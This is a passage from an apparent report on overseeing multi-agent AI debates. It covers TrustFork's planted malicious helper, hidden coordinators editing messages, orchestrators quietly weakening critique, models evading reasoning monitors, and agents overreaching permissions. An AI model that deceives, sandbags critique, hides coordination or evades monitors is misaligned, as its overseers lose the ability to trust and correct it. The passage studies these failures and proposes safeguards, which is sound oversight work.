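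An orchestrator that decides or summarises has to judge how much weight to give each reply. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) introduces TrustFork, a test of whether orchestrators follow the evidence or the label on its source.

TrustFork has 1,890 tasks, such as freeing disk space with a tool that secretly deletes too much. In each, an orchestrator model works with four helper models. Three helpers work for the user, and the fourth has private instructions that make it dangerous, such as to ignore the risk. Mao and colleagues paired each of eight orchestrators with one or more of three harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools and helpers. They tested the resulting 16 agent systems and collected 27,826 valid runs.

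Across the 16 systems, the orchestrator acted on the risky response in an average of 72.0% of cases where another helper had contradicted it. Individual systems ranged from 48.0% to 100%. GPT-5.6-Sol, one of the strongest models tested, acted on the contradicted response in 48.6% of cases with one harness and 55.4% with another.

Some orchestrators consulted too few helpers, but the main problem was that they often didn't follow safer advice when they had it. Mao and colleagues looked separately at tasks in which the orchestrator had to consult all four helpers and one of them recommended a dangerous action. A safer response was available in 84.0% of those tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%. This suggests that a debate can end badly even when somebody raises the right objection.

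Mao and colleagues changed how the system described a helper to the orchestrator without changing the helper's underlying model. For example, a model from another developer could be labeled as a member of the orchestrator's own model family. Reversing the family labels raised the share of tasks in which the orchestrator obtained the risky response from 25.9% with accurate labels to 74.6%.

The source and timing of a correction also mattered. The orchestrator still preferred the risky response in 24.0% of tasks after a correction from its own model family, compared with 3.3% after a correction from another family. The risk spread in 13.4% of tasks when the orchestrator changed course before anyone had acted, and in 56.5% when it changed course afterwards.

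The 72.0% figure comes from jobs that an orchestrator handed out to helpers, with a danger planted in each, so it is not an error rate for debates. The test also shows how good outcomes can hide poor weighing of advice. Among the eight systems that used the OpenCode harness, the two with Kimi models did the least final damage, yet they acted on contradicted advice in 92.0% and 100% of cases.

Mao and colleagues tried three defences with one orchestrator, Minimax-M3. The table shows its final harm score with each harness (higher is worse) and the time per task with OpenCode.

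| Defence | OpenCode | OpenClaw | Pi | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 16.7 | 20.6 | 153 |
| Hide the labels | 18.1 | 14.4 | 22.1 | 270 |
| Prove that the labels are genuine | 24.1 | 16.9 | 23.4 | 266 |
| Check before acting | 17.3 | 17.7 | 21.6 | 341 |

Hiding the labels helped most consistently. Across eight measures and three harnesses, it improved 20 of the 24 scores, including those for noticing risks, but it reduced final harm with only one harness. Proving that the labels were genuine increased harm with every harness. Mao and colleagues attribute this to proof making a label more persuasive without improving the advice behind it.

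The check before acting improved most measures with OpenCode and Pi but made most of them worse with OpenClaw. With OpenClaw, a safer response reached the orchestrator in only 20.0% of tasks, compared with 65.6% with OpenCode, and the check can't do much with evidence the orchestrator doesn't receive. The routing fault was in ordinary software, which is a reason to test the program as well as the model.

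In the clause 14 debate, the two sides' arguments should reach the orchestrator labeled only A and B. If swapping the names of the models behind the arguments changed the orchestrator's assessment, that would show its weighing was biased.

### Stopping

Control over when a debate ends can bias the result more than one might expect. Suppose that two debaters are equally good and that each round moves the judge one step towards either side with equal probability. After three rounds, each side is ahead half the time. But if the orchestrator ends the debate as soon as its favourite is ahead, and otherwise runs all three rounds, the favourite wins 62.5% of the time, because it is ahead at some point in five of the eight equally likely sequences.

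| Maximum number of rounds | Favourite wins with a fixed end | Favourite wins if the orchestrator picks the end |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50.0% | 62.5% |
| 5 | 50.0% | 68.8% |
| 9 | 50.0% | 75.4% |

This can happen without anyone writing a weak or false argument. The table only gives the arithmetic for coin tosses, though, and real debates work differently. The evidence from actual systems concerns poor timing rather than favouritism. In one debate that Hu and colleagues describe, the right answer had already come up, but the untrained moderator asked for more rounds. One debater then argued that none of the options quite fitted and chose a wrong one, and the discussion drifted towards that answer. The trained moderator stopped the debate before it drifted.

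It takes more than one debate to detect a bias in when the orchestrator stops, but a few dozen can be enough. If the winning side also had the last word in most of the debates that ended early, someone should check how the orchestrator decides to stop. Fixing the number of rounds removes that decision. If that wastes too much money, an alternative is to let either side demand one more round.

Another safeguard is to state the stopping test in advance and log its results. The moderator in *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) stops the debate when disagreement has levelled off, the two positions overlap more and the evidence is good enough. This leaves a record that someone can audit. However, the moderator itself scores the arguments, so its judgments still affect when the debate ends. The measures of agreement also don't reveal when both sides have settled on the same mistake.

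### Summaries and human groups

A summary can be accurate in every sentence and still favour one side, for instance by giving one debater's reasons but only the other's conclusion. The best measurements of this power come from experiments in which a model guided a discussion between people. These experiments also provide some of the best evidence that a model in this role can help.

In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three people to choose the best of three job candidates. Each person had some facts that the others lacked, and the group could identify the best candidate only by combining those facts. In two-thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the chat. After each message, it scored how useful it would be to summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member or argue for another candidate, and it stepped in only if one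 of these scored above 70 out of 100. It had no access to the candidates' ratings or the correct answer.

With the facilitator, 56.5% of groups chose the right candidate, compared with 32.6% without it. A group counted as right only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and facilitation also made unanimous votes more likely. Some of the gain may therefore come from groups where one member would otherwise have voted differently. But greater agreement can't fully explain the gain in groups where everyone saw the facilitator's messages, because their members also revealed more of their private facts about the best candidate, 2.3 on average compared with 1.7.

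*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) studied a decision with no right answer. Groups of three had five minutes to discuss how to divide money between charities, and their choices helped determine how the researchers gave away $7,200. In the larger of two studies, 225 groups each tried three conditions: no facilitator, a model that mainly summarised, and a model that stepped in when it detected problems such as agreement without reasons.

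Neither facilitator significantly changed consensus. Most groups already agreed closely after talking, so there was little room to improve. But the facilitators did change where some of the money went. The share given to one charity, the Global Fund for Women, was 5.5 percentage points smaller with the second facilitator and 3.8 points smaller with the summarising one.

The transcripts suggest that the facilitators influenced the allocations by repeatedly restating the divisions participants had proposed, including unusual ones, so that an offhand suggestion became a reference point for everyone's arguments. This can happen even when the summaries are accurate. Parisi and colleagues treat the shifts between charities as an exploratory finding, so their exact size needs confirmation, and the study had no human facilitators for comparison.

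People were poor at noticing any of this. They preferred having a facilitator, often because it made the discussion feel more inclusive, but turns were no more evenly divided than before. Participants' satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that a process was fair.

It makes sense that the two experiments came out differently. The hiring groups needed to share scattered facts, and a neutral push to do so moved them towards the right answer. The charity groups had nothing to discover, so a push could only move them towards somebody's preference. The lawyer's debate resembles both, since the contract contains facts to find and the meaning of the renewal partly depends on judgement.

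A reader can detect a distorted summary by comparing it with the transcript and checking which points it repeats, shortens or drops. To reduce the risk, the orchestrator can give both sides the same number of words. The debaters can also read the draft, since the one arguing against termination has a strong incentive to point out that clause 3 is missing.

### Hidden coordination

Córdova and colleagues also compared a facilitator that wrote to the whole group with one that wrote to each member privately. Both versions led to the right choice in 26 of 46 groups, so letting everyone see the facilitator's messages did not reduce accuracy in that task. Participants rated the shared version higher on almost every question.

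Fukui (2026), in *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*, asks whether hidden coordination actively harms a group of models. The experiment had 365 runs, each with five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In some groups, one copy led openly. In others, one copy coordinated in secret, and the rest received its edited versions of the discussion as automatic policy updates. The remaining groups had no leader.

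In one part of the experiment, a fictional housing system made increasingly abusive demands of the group. Fukui calculated a "dissociation index", which rises when models write more private notes and more protective words and falls when they use more sexual words. Among groups with detailed ethical instructions, those with a hidden coordinator scored almost one standard deviation higher than those with a visible leader. The hidden coordinators made 43.7% of their contributions privately, compared with 11.2% for the models they coordinated.

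Fukui interprets this as a distortion of the models' internal states that ordinary tests would miss, but the evidence doesn't establish this. The index counts keywords, and nobody has validated it against human judgements. The hidden coordinator was also told in its instructions that the others could not see its statements directly, which gave it an obvious reason to say less in public. Apart from a small pilot with another model, all the data come from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

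In the other part, the groups reviewed a software specification with three planted errors. All 125 groups found at least one, so the test was too easy to show any difference between kinds of leadership. The scoring was also too lenient, because the keywords it used to detect errors appeared in all 60 reviews of a specification without planted errors.

So the experiment gives no sign that hidden coordination makes the work worse, and only a weak indication that it changes how models behave. The better reason for openness is that a debater can ask for the original message if it is told the orchestrator shortened it, but not if it mistakes the shortened version for an automatic update. Labeling every edited message with its editor takes almost no effort.

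### Poor work without notice

An orchestrator can also distort a result by doing its job badly and not mentioning it. This risk is hypothetical and has not been measured.

A model in charge of critique can weaken it in many ways, such as choosing a weak critic, giving the critic too little information, or accepting its first reply without a follow-up. The engineer is then truthfully told that the critic found no serious faults, but cannot tell from this whether the work is sound or the critique was poor.

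Reading the orchestrator's written reasoning may help, but it isn't enough. In a September 2026 safety overview of its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI reported that models of this class could evade monitors that read their reasoning. That finding came largely from tests in which the model had instructions to evade the monitors. Overall, Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

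Planted faults are a more direct check. Suppose critics normally catch 80% of the faults a team plants in its code. A critic that performs just as well under the orchestrator would find five or fewer out of ten only about 3% of the time. Smaller shortfalls are much harder to detect. To have a four in five chance of detecting a drop from 80% to 70% at the usual significance level, the team would need about 290 planted faults reviewed under the orchestrator and as many reviewed without it. Someone therefore has to keep records across many reviews to detect a gap like that.

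### Safeguards against a biased orchestrator

The most reliable safeguard is to give the orchestrator less to decide. A program can randomize the speaking order, forward every reply in full, hide the models' names and stop after a fixed number of rounds. This makes the process somewhat less flexible, since a program can't detect that a debater has dodged a point. The orchestrator still controls the wording, the follow-up questions and the summary.

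Different models can share the remaining work. Some designs in Motger and colleagues' survey use one model to lead, summarise and judge the debate, so the same bias can affect every stage. A separate summariser should preferably come from another developer. This fits TrustFork's finding that orchestrators were more likely to accept corrections from another model family, though TrustFork did not test summaries. A separate summariser need not cost much if *WISE*'s result with a weaker orchestrator holds for other tasks.

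The debaters also need a way to reach the person without going through the orchestrator. In the clause 14 debate, each could write fifty words at the bottom of the lawyer's page, and the orchestrator couldn't edit them. The idea is untested, and a debater could waste the space on more advocacy. But the debaters argue for opposite verdicts, so if an omission helps one, the other has a reason to report it.

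Finally, somebody can test the orchestrator by changing one of its choices and rerunning the debate. The models could debate the lawyer's question four times, with each side speaking first once under each of two wordings. If all four debates reach the same verdict, order and wording probably didn't decide it. If the verdict changes with the speaking order, she knows that the arguments alone haven't settled the question and that she should spend her afternoon on clauses 3 and 14.

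Models can also change their answers by chance. Chataigner and colleagues therefore repeated their runs without any planted reply, and some models still changed a substantial share of their decisions. The lawyer needs the same comparison. If swapping the order changes the verdict no more often than a plain repeat does, she has no evidence that the order caused the change.

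## Which decisions people keep and how to spend their time

The lawyer has one afternoon, and rerunning debates and reading logs would use up most of it. She needs a few oversight points where her decision can still change the result. Approving every message between the debaters would leave her no time for clause 3, and if she read only the final page, the orchestrator would already have made every other choice.

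### Six oversight points

A person can step in at six points in an exchange, listed here in the order they occur. At any of them, the person can have a formal role but no real control, and the last column describes how that happens.

| Oversight point | What the person must see | What the person can do | When the point is only nominal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving the question and rules | The original request next to the orchestrator's wording, with the sides, limits and documents | Change any of these or cancel the run | The debate has already started, or only the new wording is visible |
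| Interrupting or redirecting the run | The exchange as it happens, including the orchestrator's instructions | Stop it, correct a fact or send a debater back to a point | The run ends before anyone could read it, or the orchestrator can drop the person's message |
| Handling escalated disputes | The exact point in dispute, both sides' words and the source | Rule on it, ask for evidence or leave it open | The orchestrator alone decides what to escalate |
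| Giving the verdict | Both cases and the passages they rely on, before any recommendation | Pick a side, reject both or reopen the debate | The page names a winner and leaves no time to check |
| Releasing the output | The exact text, its recipients and any effects that nobody can undo | Edit, delay or refuse it | The person approves a summary and a different text goes out |
| Auditing a sample afterwards | Full logs of runs picked at random | Correct past results, change the rules or suspend the system | The orchestrator picks the sample, or nobody can act on the findings |

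Approving the question takes the least time. In two minutes, the lawyer can compare her own request, "Can we get out of this early?", with the orchestrator's version, "Does clause 14 permit termination?" She may notice that the new question leaves out every other clause that could end the contract. She is unlikely to discover the omission later, because the debaters argue only about the question they receive.

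Interrupting a debate is useful mainly when the person knows something the models don't. If a lawyer reviewing a contract remembers a letter in which the supplier agreed to change clause 3, continuing the debate wastes money until both debaters have read the letter.

Papamarkou and colleagues suggest that an orchestrator should escalate to a person when its confidence rests on fragile evidence, and that users could control this with a simple confidence threshold. But the orchestrator would still rely on its own estimate of its confidence. It seems safer to let each debater send one dispute to the lawyer, even if the orchestrator considers it settled.

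The verdict and the release are separate decisions. The lawyer may conclude that clause 14 permits termination and still hold back the notice, perhaps because her company needs the software until March. She can revise her opinion more easily than she can take back a notice the supplier has read.

### Approval fatigue

Adding oversight points until a person approves everything can make that person stop paying close attention to what they approve. Many of the AI agents that programmers use ask permission before running a command or changing a file, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue.

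Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment on this. In coding sessions with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one permission prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

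The testers worked in a test environment and had no projects of their own at risk, so engineers at work might do better. This difference explains their low starting point more easily than their decline during a session.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Part of this gap must arise because most prompts concern routine commands that deserve approval, while a plan can be wrong in many ways. Still, people seem to exercise judgement when they review a whole plan. This is a reason to ask the lawyer about the question and the rules rather than about every message.

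Programmers describe themselves as more careful than those figures suggest. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that clicking something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster.

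Some prompts are also hard to judge even when read carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. An orchestrator that asks the lawyer to "approve round 3" gives her just as little information to base a decision on.

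Better permission prompts can help. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested an interface that lets users limit a permission, for instance to emails within one company. Participants granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often with it as with the standard interface, though there were only 16 of them. Thirteen said they normally click "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away.

### Deciding in advance

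Another possible remedy is to have people set rules once, before the agent starts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task.

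One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model let some actions through and asked about the rest. The third group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

The people who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, compared with 53.9% for the group with a model reviewer and 39.6% for the group with standing rules. After a correction for multiple comparisons, the standing-rules group did significantly worse than the people who decided on every action, but its difference from the model-reviewer group was not statistically significant.

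The rules failed because most of them postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and when the assistant did ask about an overreaching action, they approved it two-thirds of the time. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133. "Never" rules blocked another 31 overreaching actions without anyone being asked.

Some approvals were reasonable. All 31 rule-writers whom the assistant asked let it phone the airport to confirm a flight, which the task didn't require but many travellers would welcome. Yan assigned later recruits only to the group with standing rules, so the comparison isn't fully randomized. Participants in all three groups reported high control, so feeling in control is poor evidence of having it.

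The lawyer can settle some decisions in advance with rules such as "stop after three rounds" and "send nothing to the supplier." The instruction "ask me if anything important comes up" settles nothing in advance, and it also leaves the orchestrator to decide what is important.

Claude Code's automatic mode combines both approaches. A model checks each action and blocks the risky ones. If it blocks three in a row or twenty in a session, the tool goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A debate could work similarly. A program would enforce the fixed rules and alert the lawyer only if it repeatedly had to block the orchestrator.

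### Steering several models at once

*ARGSBASE* (Turkstra, Nabhani and Al-Khatib, 2026) makes the user a participant in the discussion. A moderator model runs an exchange between two other models and the user, who gets at least one of every three turns. Another model updates a side panel with a summary, the points of agreement, the open questions and a map of the arguments.

The moderator couldn't reliably follow all the turn-taking rules, so Turkstra and colleagues moved some of them into ordinary code, such as the rule that no one speaks twice in a row. Anyone who wants to guarantee a person a turn should probably enforce that in code too.

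All twelve people who tried the system found it easy to use and agreed that it helped them consider several perspectives. The study didn't test whether they reached better decisions. The system guarantees the user a turn but doesn't allow interruptions, because the text box works only during that turn. In Claude Code's agent teams, the user can step in at any time but has no guaranteed turn.

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupt or redirect agents, and 52.3% said they check the result afterwards. Several agents are harder to watch than one. One interviewee could not tell what the secondary agents were doing or what instructions they had received. A side panel might help, but the lawyer would then depend on what the model behind it included.

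Salerno and colleagues also recommend letting people specify whether they are refusing one action or a whole approach. In the clause 14 debate, if the lawyer rejects only the reply based on clause 3's heading, the debater may argue from another heading. If she rules out all arguments from headings, the orchestrator should pass that ruling to both sides and apply it for the rest of the debate.

The timing of these decisions also seems to matter to users. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred to confirm an agent's work at points during a task rather than only at the end. In a debate, a natural point is after the opening arguments, when the lawyer can see what the dispute is about and the later rounds haven't yet run.

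### What Article 14 requires

For some uses of AI in the European Union, the law will soon set minimum conditions for human oversight. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems and requires a design that lets people oversee them effectively while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text. It requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to enable overseers to:

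- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight measures that fit the risk, the context and how independently the system acts. It doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. The strictest rule concerns remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

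None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July 2026 and set two dates.

| High-risk systems | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Systems for uses listed in Annex III of the Act | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems that fall under the product-safety laws listed in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

Annex III covers uses in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the general date for high-risk systems had been 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

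Debate between models doesn't by itself make a system high-risk. A system that used debates to rank job applicants would probably fall under the employment category, but the one the lawyer uses to review her own company's contract probably would not.

The duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias may not prevent it, given the evidence on approval fatigue. A provider could put a warning in the manual and then have the system request approval fifty times an hour, which would probably make the bias worse. The law firm DLA Piper advises organisations to record and analyse overrides. This is useful because an overseer who never overrides anything may have an excellent system or may have stopped reading its outputs. Occasionally inserting an output with a known error would help to tell which.

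### The theory of human cost

However good the interface is, a person still has to read some material. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) examines how little a judge can read and still reach the right verdict.

Their method is cross-examination. One debater writes out every step of a calculation, the other points to a single step that is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. (Barnes and Christiano used the same name for questioning a saved copy of a debater, which is a different procedure.)

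Take a yes-or-no question f about an input x that is n bits long. Alice argues that the answer is 0, for no, and Bob argues that it is 1, for yes. They take turns writing single bits, α₁, β₁, α₂, β₂ and so on, up to a fixed number k each. A judge M reads some bits of the input and the transcript, choosing each one in light of those already read, and announces 0 or 1. The debate works if the honest side can always win:

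if f(x) = 1, then ∀α₁ ∃β₁ … ∀αₖ ∃βₖ M(x, α, β) = 1

if f(x) = 0, then ∃α₁ ∀β₁ … ∃αₖ ∀βₖ M(x, α, β) = 0

The first line means whatever Alice writes, Bob has replies that lead the judge to the right answer. The second gives Alice the same guarantee when she is right. The debate query complexity of f, or DQC(f), is the smallest number of bits the judge must be able to read for such a debate to exist, however long the transcript is.

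Any calculation of this kind can run on a circuit of simple gates, each of which turns two bits into one. An AND gate, for example, gives 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that

DQC(f) ≤ log₂(number of gates) + 3

With 1,024 gates, the debate goes as follows.

1. Alice writes down the value of all 1,024 gates, ending with the answer.
2. Bob names one gate. Its address takes 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024.
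3. The judge reads Bob's 10 bits, then Alice's value for that gate and the values of its two inputs.
4. If her value doesn't follow from the inputs, Bob wins. He also wins if he points to the last gate and she has written a 1 there, since that concedes the question. Otherwise Alice wins.

The judge reads 10 + 1 + 2 = 13 bits. If every gate followed from its inputs, the final answer would be right, so if the answer is false, there must be at least one bad gate for Bob to find. If Alice is honest, there is none. Without Bob, a judge checking gates at random would need about 512 checks on average to find a single bad one.

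Doubling the number of gates adds only one bit to what the judge must read. By the general theorem, the judge needs only a number of bits proportional to log n for any question an efficient debate can decide. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate around 20 bits for a million-bit question, which is about the minimum for a question that depends on every bit of its input. Letting the judge pick bits at random lowers this minimum by at most about three bits if the judge must be right at least two-thirds of the time. For a circuit with a trillion gates, the upper bound is only 43 bits.

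The proof's biggest gap is that it assumes debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob has to find the bad gate, which an obfuscated argument prevents. Alice also has to write out the whole calculation, which may be impossible for an argument that rests partly on experience or taste.

The judge's final check also has to be exact. Anyone can confirm that 1 AND 0 doesn't make 1, but the lawyer may spend half an hour reading clause 3 and still be unsure what it means. The theory measures her work in bits, so it doesn't account for that time. If she gets that one step wrong, she gets the verdict wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language models scale this way, and what happens when the judge has to supply human values.

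The method is still worth copying where a check is nearly exact. The debater arguing for termination can number the steps of its argument, and its opponent can name the one step it disputes and the clause that contradicts it. The lawyer then spends her half hour on that step. If the opponent can't name such a step, the lawyer shouldn't assume the argument is sound.

### When agreement needs checking

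A person who oversees many exchanges has to choose which ones to check. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni, 2026) calculates when it is wrong to choose the ones with close votes, even though a five-to-four verdict looks less reliable than a unanimous one.

In the calculation, nine models vote yes or no. Each is normally wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others. But in one case out of ten they share a failure, for instance because they all read the same faulty document, and each is then wrong far more often. A verifier who is wrong only 2% of the time can replace the majority's verdict in some cases.

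Suppose the models are wrong 90% of the time during a shared failure. The chance that all nine are wrong together is then 0.9⁹, or 39%, and since shared failures make up a tenth of cases, this happens in 3.9% of all cases. All nine are right together in about 12.1% of cases. The share of unanimous verdicts that are wrong is therefore

3.9 / (3.9 + 12.1) = 24%

If the models are wrong 80% of the time during a shared failure, the same calculation gives 10%. The table compares three ways to allocate the same number of checks, which cover about a quarter of the cases. A close vote means six to three or five to four. The two columns of error rates before checking follow from the model's assumptions, and the last three columns show the share of all verdicts that are wrong after checking.

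| Error rate during a shared failure | Close votes wrong before checking | Unanimous votes wrong before checking | After checking close votes | After random checks | After checking where it helps most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15.9% | 10.0% | 7.93% | 9.06% | 7.93% |
| 90% | 9.4% | 24.3% | 9.98% | 9.41% | 6.73% |

Checking close votes is the best policy in the first row, but in the second it does worse than picking cases at random, and the best policy is to start with the unanimous verdicts. A strong enough shared failure moves the models' mistakes from close votes to unanimous ones.

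This calculation uses imaginary voters, so it doesn't measure how often real models fail together. The unanimous wrong answers in Hu and colleagues' test show that they can. Agreement after a debate is probably even weaker evidence, because conformity can turn a split vote into a unanimous one, so the orchestrator should show people the votes the models cast before reading each other's answers.

The person who checks also needs a separate source of evidence. In the 80% scenario, if the verifier always makes the same mistake as the models during a shared failure, checking every case leaves 11.80% of verdicts wrong, slightly more than the 11.57% with no checking. If the models read an outdated copy of the contract, the lawyer gains little by checking their quotations against the same copy.

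A team can't learn from the calculation which row of the table applies to it. Krishnamaneni recommends checking some cases at every level of agreement to find out, and recording which sources the models shared.

### How to spend 200 checks

Suppose the lawyer's company asks the same kind of question about 1,000 supplier contracts. Several models vote on each, and the legal department has time to check 200 verdicts. The votes are unanimous on 800 contracts and split on the other 200. If 5% of the unanimous verdicts and 30% of the split ones are wrong, there are 40 errors among the unanimous verdicts and 60 among the split ones. For simplicity, assume the lawyers' checks are always right.

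If the department checks every split verdict, it finds all 60 errors there. If it moves 50 of those checks to unanimous verdicts picked at random, it finds on average

150 × 0.30 + 50 × 0.05 = 47.5 errors

That is about 12 fewer, which is a real drawback, but the random checks let the department estimate the errors that nobody had flagged. Without them, 5% is only a guess. The next table shows what happens if the true figure is 24%, as in Krishnamaneni's harsher scenario.

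| Checks | If 5% of unanimous verdicts are wrong | If 24% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 200 split | 60 errors found, 40 left | 60 errors found, 192 left |
| 150 split, 50 unanimous | 47.5 found, 52.5 left | 57 found, 195 left |

A department that checks only the split verdicts finds 60 errors in both situations, so it can't tell which one it is in. If it checked 50 unanimous verdicts at random, it would expect to find two or three errors in the first situation, where 5% are wrong, and 12 in the second, where 24% are wrong. It would find six or more errors less than 4% of the time in the first situation and about 99% of the time in the second.

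Fifty random checks are too few to distinguish a 5% error rate from an 8% one. If the department runs a similar batch every month and the error rate stays about the same, it can pool the results for a better estimate. It may then decide to use fewer random checks, but if it dropped them altogether, it would miss new failures that the models share, such as errors from a faulty template they have all started to read.

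Even at 24%, checking a split verdict is more likely to find an error than checking a unanimous one. But a figure that high is a reason to look for what the wrong verdicts have in common. If most of them rely on the same outdated template, replacing it and running those contracts again could fix more errors than checking verdicts one at a time.

The department also knows that the 50 unchecked split verdicts are in doubt, which it wouldn't know about a unanimous error. It can mark those 50 as unresolved and send no notices based on them until someone has time to look. A random-number generator should pick which unanimous cases people check, because a sample chosen by the orchestrator could miss the contracts it handled badly.

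## How well people judge a debate

The plan for allocating 200 checks assumed that the lawyers who make them are always right. In experiments, people who judge debates are often wrong, and their error rate depends heavily on what the debaters can show them.

### Debates about a story

The first results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues paid writers to argue for a right and a wrong answer to questions about science-fiction stories. Judges could see the whole story but had only 90 seconds to choose an answer. They were more accurate when they were also given quoted passages, but adding the writers' arguments to those passages didn't improve their accuracy further.

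The writers hadn't replied to each other, which might have been the problem. So *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) added a round of counter-arguments and gave judges up to five minutes per judgement. Judges who saw only the story and the quotations were right 74.8% of the time, while those who also read the arguments were right 72.2% of the time. The difference could be due to chance.

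In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) got a better result by hiding the story from the judge. The debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team, could read it and reveal short passages, which the software marked as genuine. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after a consultancy, where the consultant defended the wrong answer in half the sessions.

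When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage, and judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 kept repeating quotations and was bad at deceiving judges. Judges who questioned a GPT-4 consultant were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer, but 74% when it defended the right one.

A few months later, Khan and colleagues again found an advantage for debate, this time using model debaters. Human judges reached 88% accuracy with debate, ten points more than with consultancy. Letting judges question the debaters between rounds made no difference to accuracy, which helps the lawyer, who may only have time to read a finished transcript.

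Debate is more likely to do well in this kind of test because the story is hidden from the judges. They start with almost no information, so any genuine quotation helps, and the side with the right answer usually has better passages to quote. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates with verified evidence. They point out that without verification, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is true, and the judge would be unable to tell.

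Quotations can't explain the whole gain, though. In Michael and colleagues' study, the human consultants revealed 5.8% of the story and the debaters only 3.5%, yet the consultants' judges did worse. In 52% of the wrong verdicts after a consultancy, the judge had failed to get a dishonest consultant to reveal the decisive passage, which an opponent would have had every reason to quote.

### Judges who already have an opinion

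In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which many people have strong views. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream beliefs about the disease and half with sceptical ones, and had two copies of GPT-4o debate factual claims about it, citing sources. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Judges who started with the right answer kept it only 49.3% of the time when a consultant argued against it.

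Rahman and colleagues also checked whether judges' confidence was justified. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability a judge gives an answer and 1 if the answer is right or 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better, and a judge who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, so after consultancies they did worse than if they had always answered 50%.

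*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a consultancy judge, so this matters outside the laboratory. But these figures exaggerate the everyday risk, because an ordinary chatbot doesn't argue for a false answer half the time.

### The October 2026 experiment

The most detailed evidence on how debate affects people's beliefs comes from Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They analysed the verdicts of 507 people on ten scientific and technical topics that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and exascale computing. Participants in the main debate condition went through four steps.

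1. Choose between two general statements, for example that humans have or haven't built reliable supersonic aircraft. The researchers used the answers to balance the number of people who started with a right and a wrong general belief.
2. Choose between two specific statements on the same topic, and rate confidence in the choice from 0 to 100.
3. Read three rounds of debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one of the specific statements in at most 100 words a turn.
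4. Choose between the specific statements again, and give a new confidence rating.

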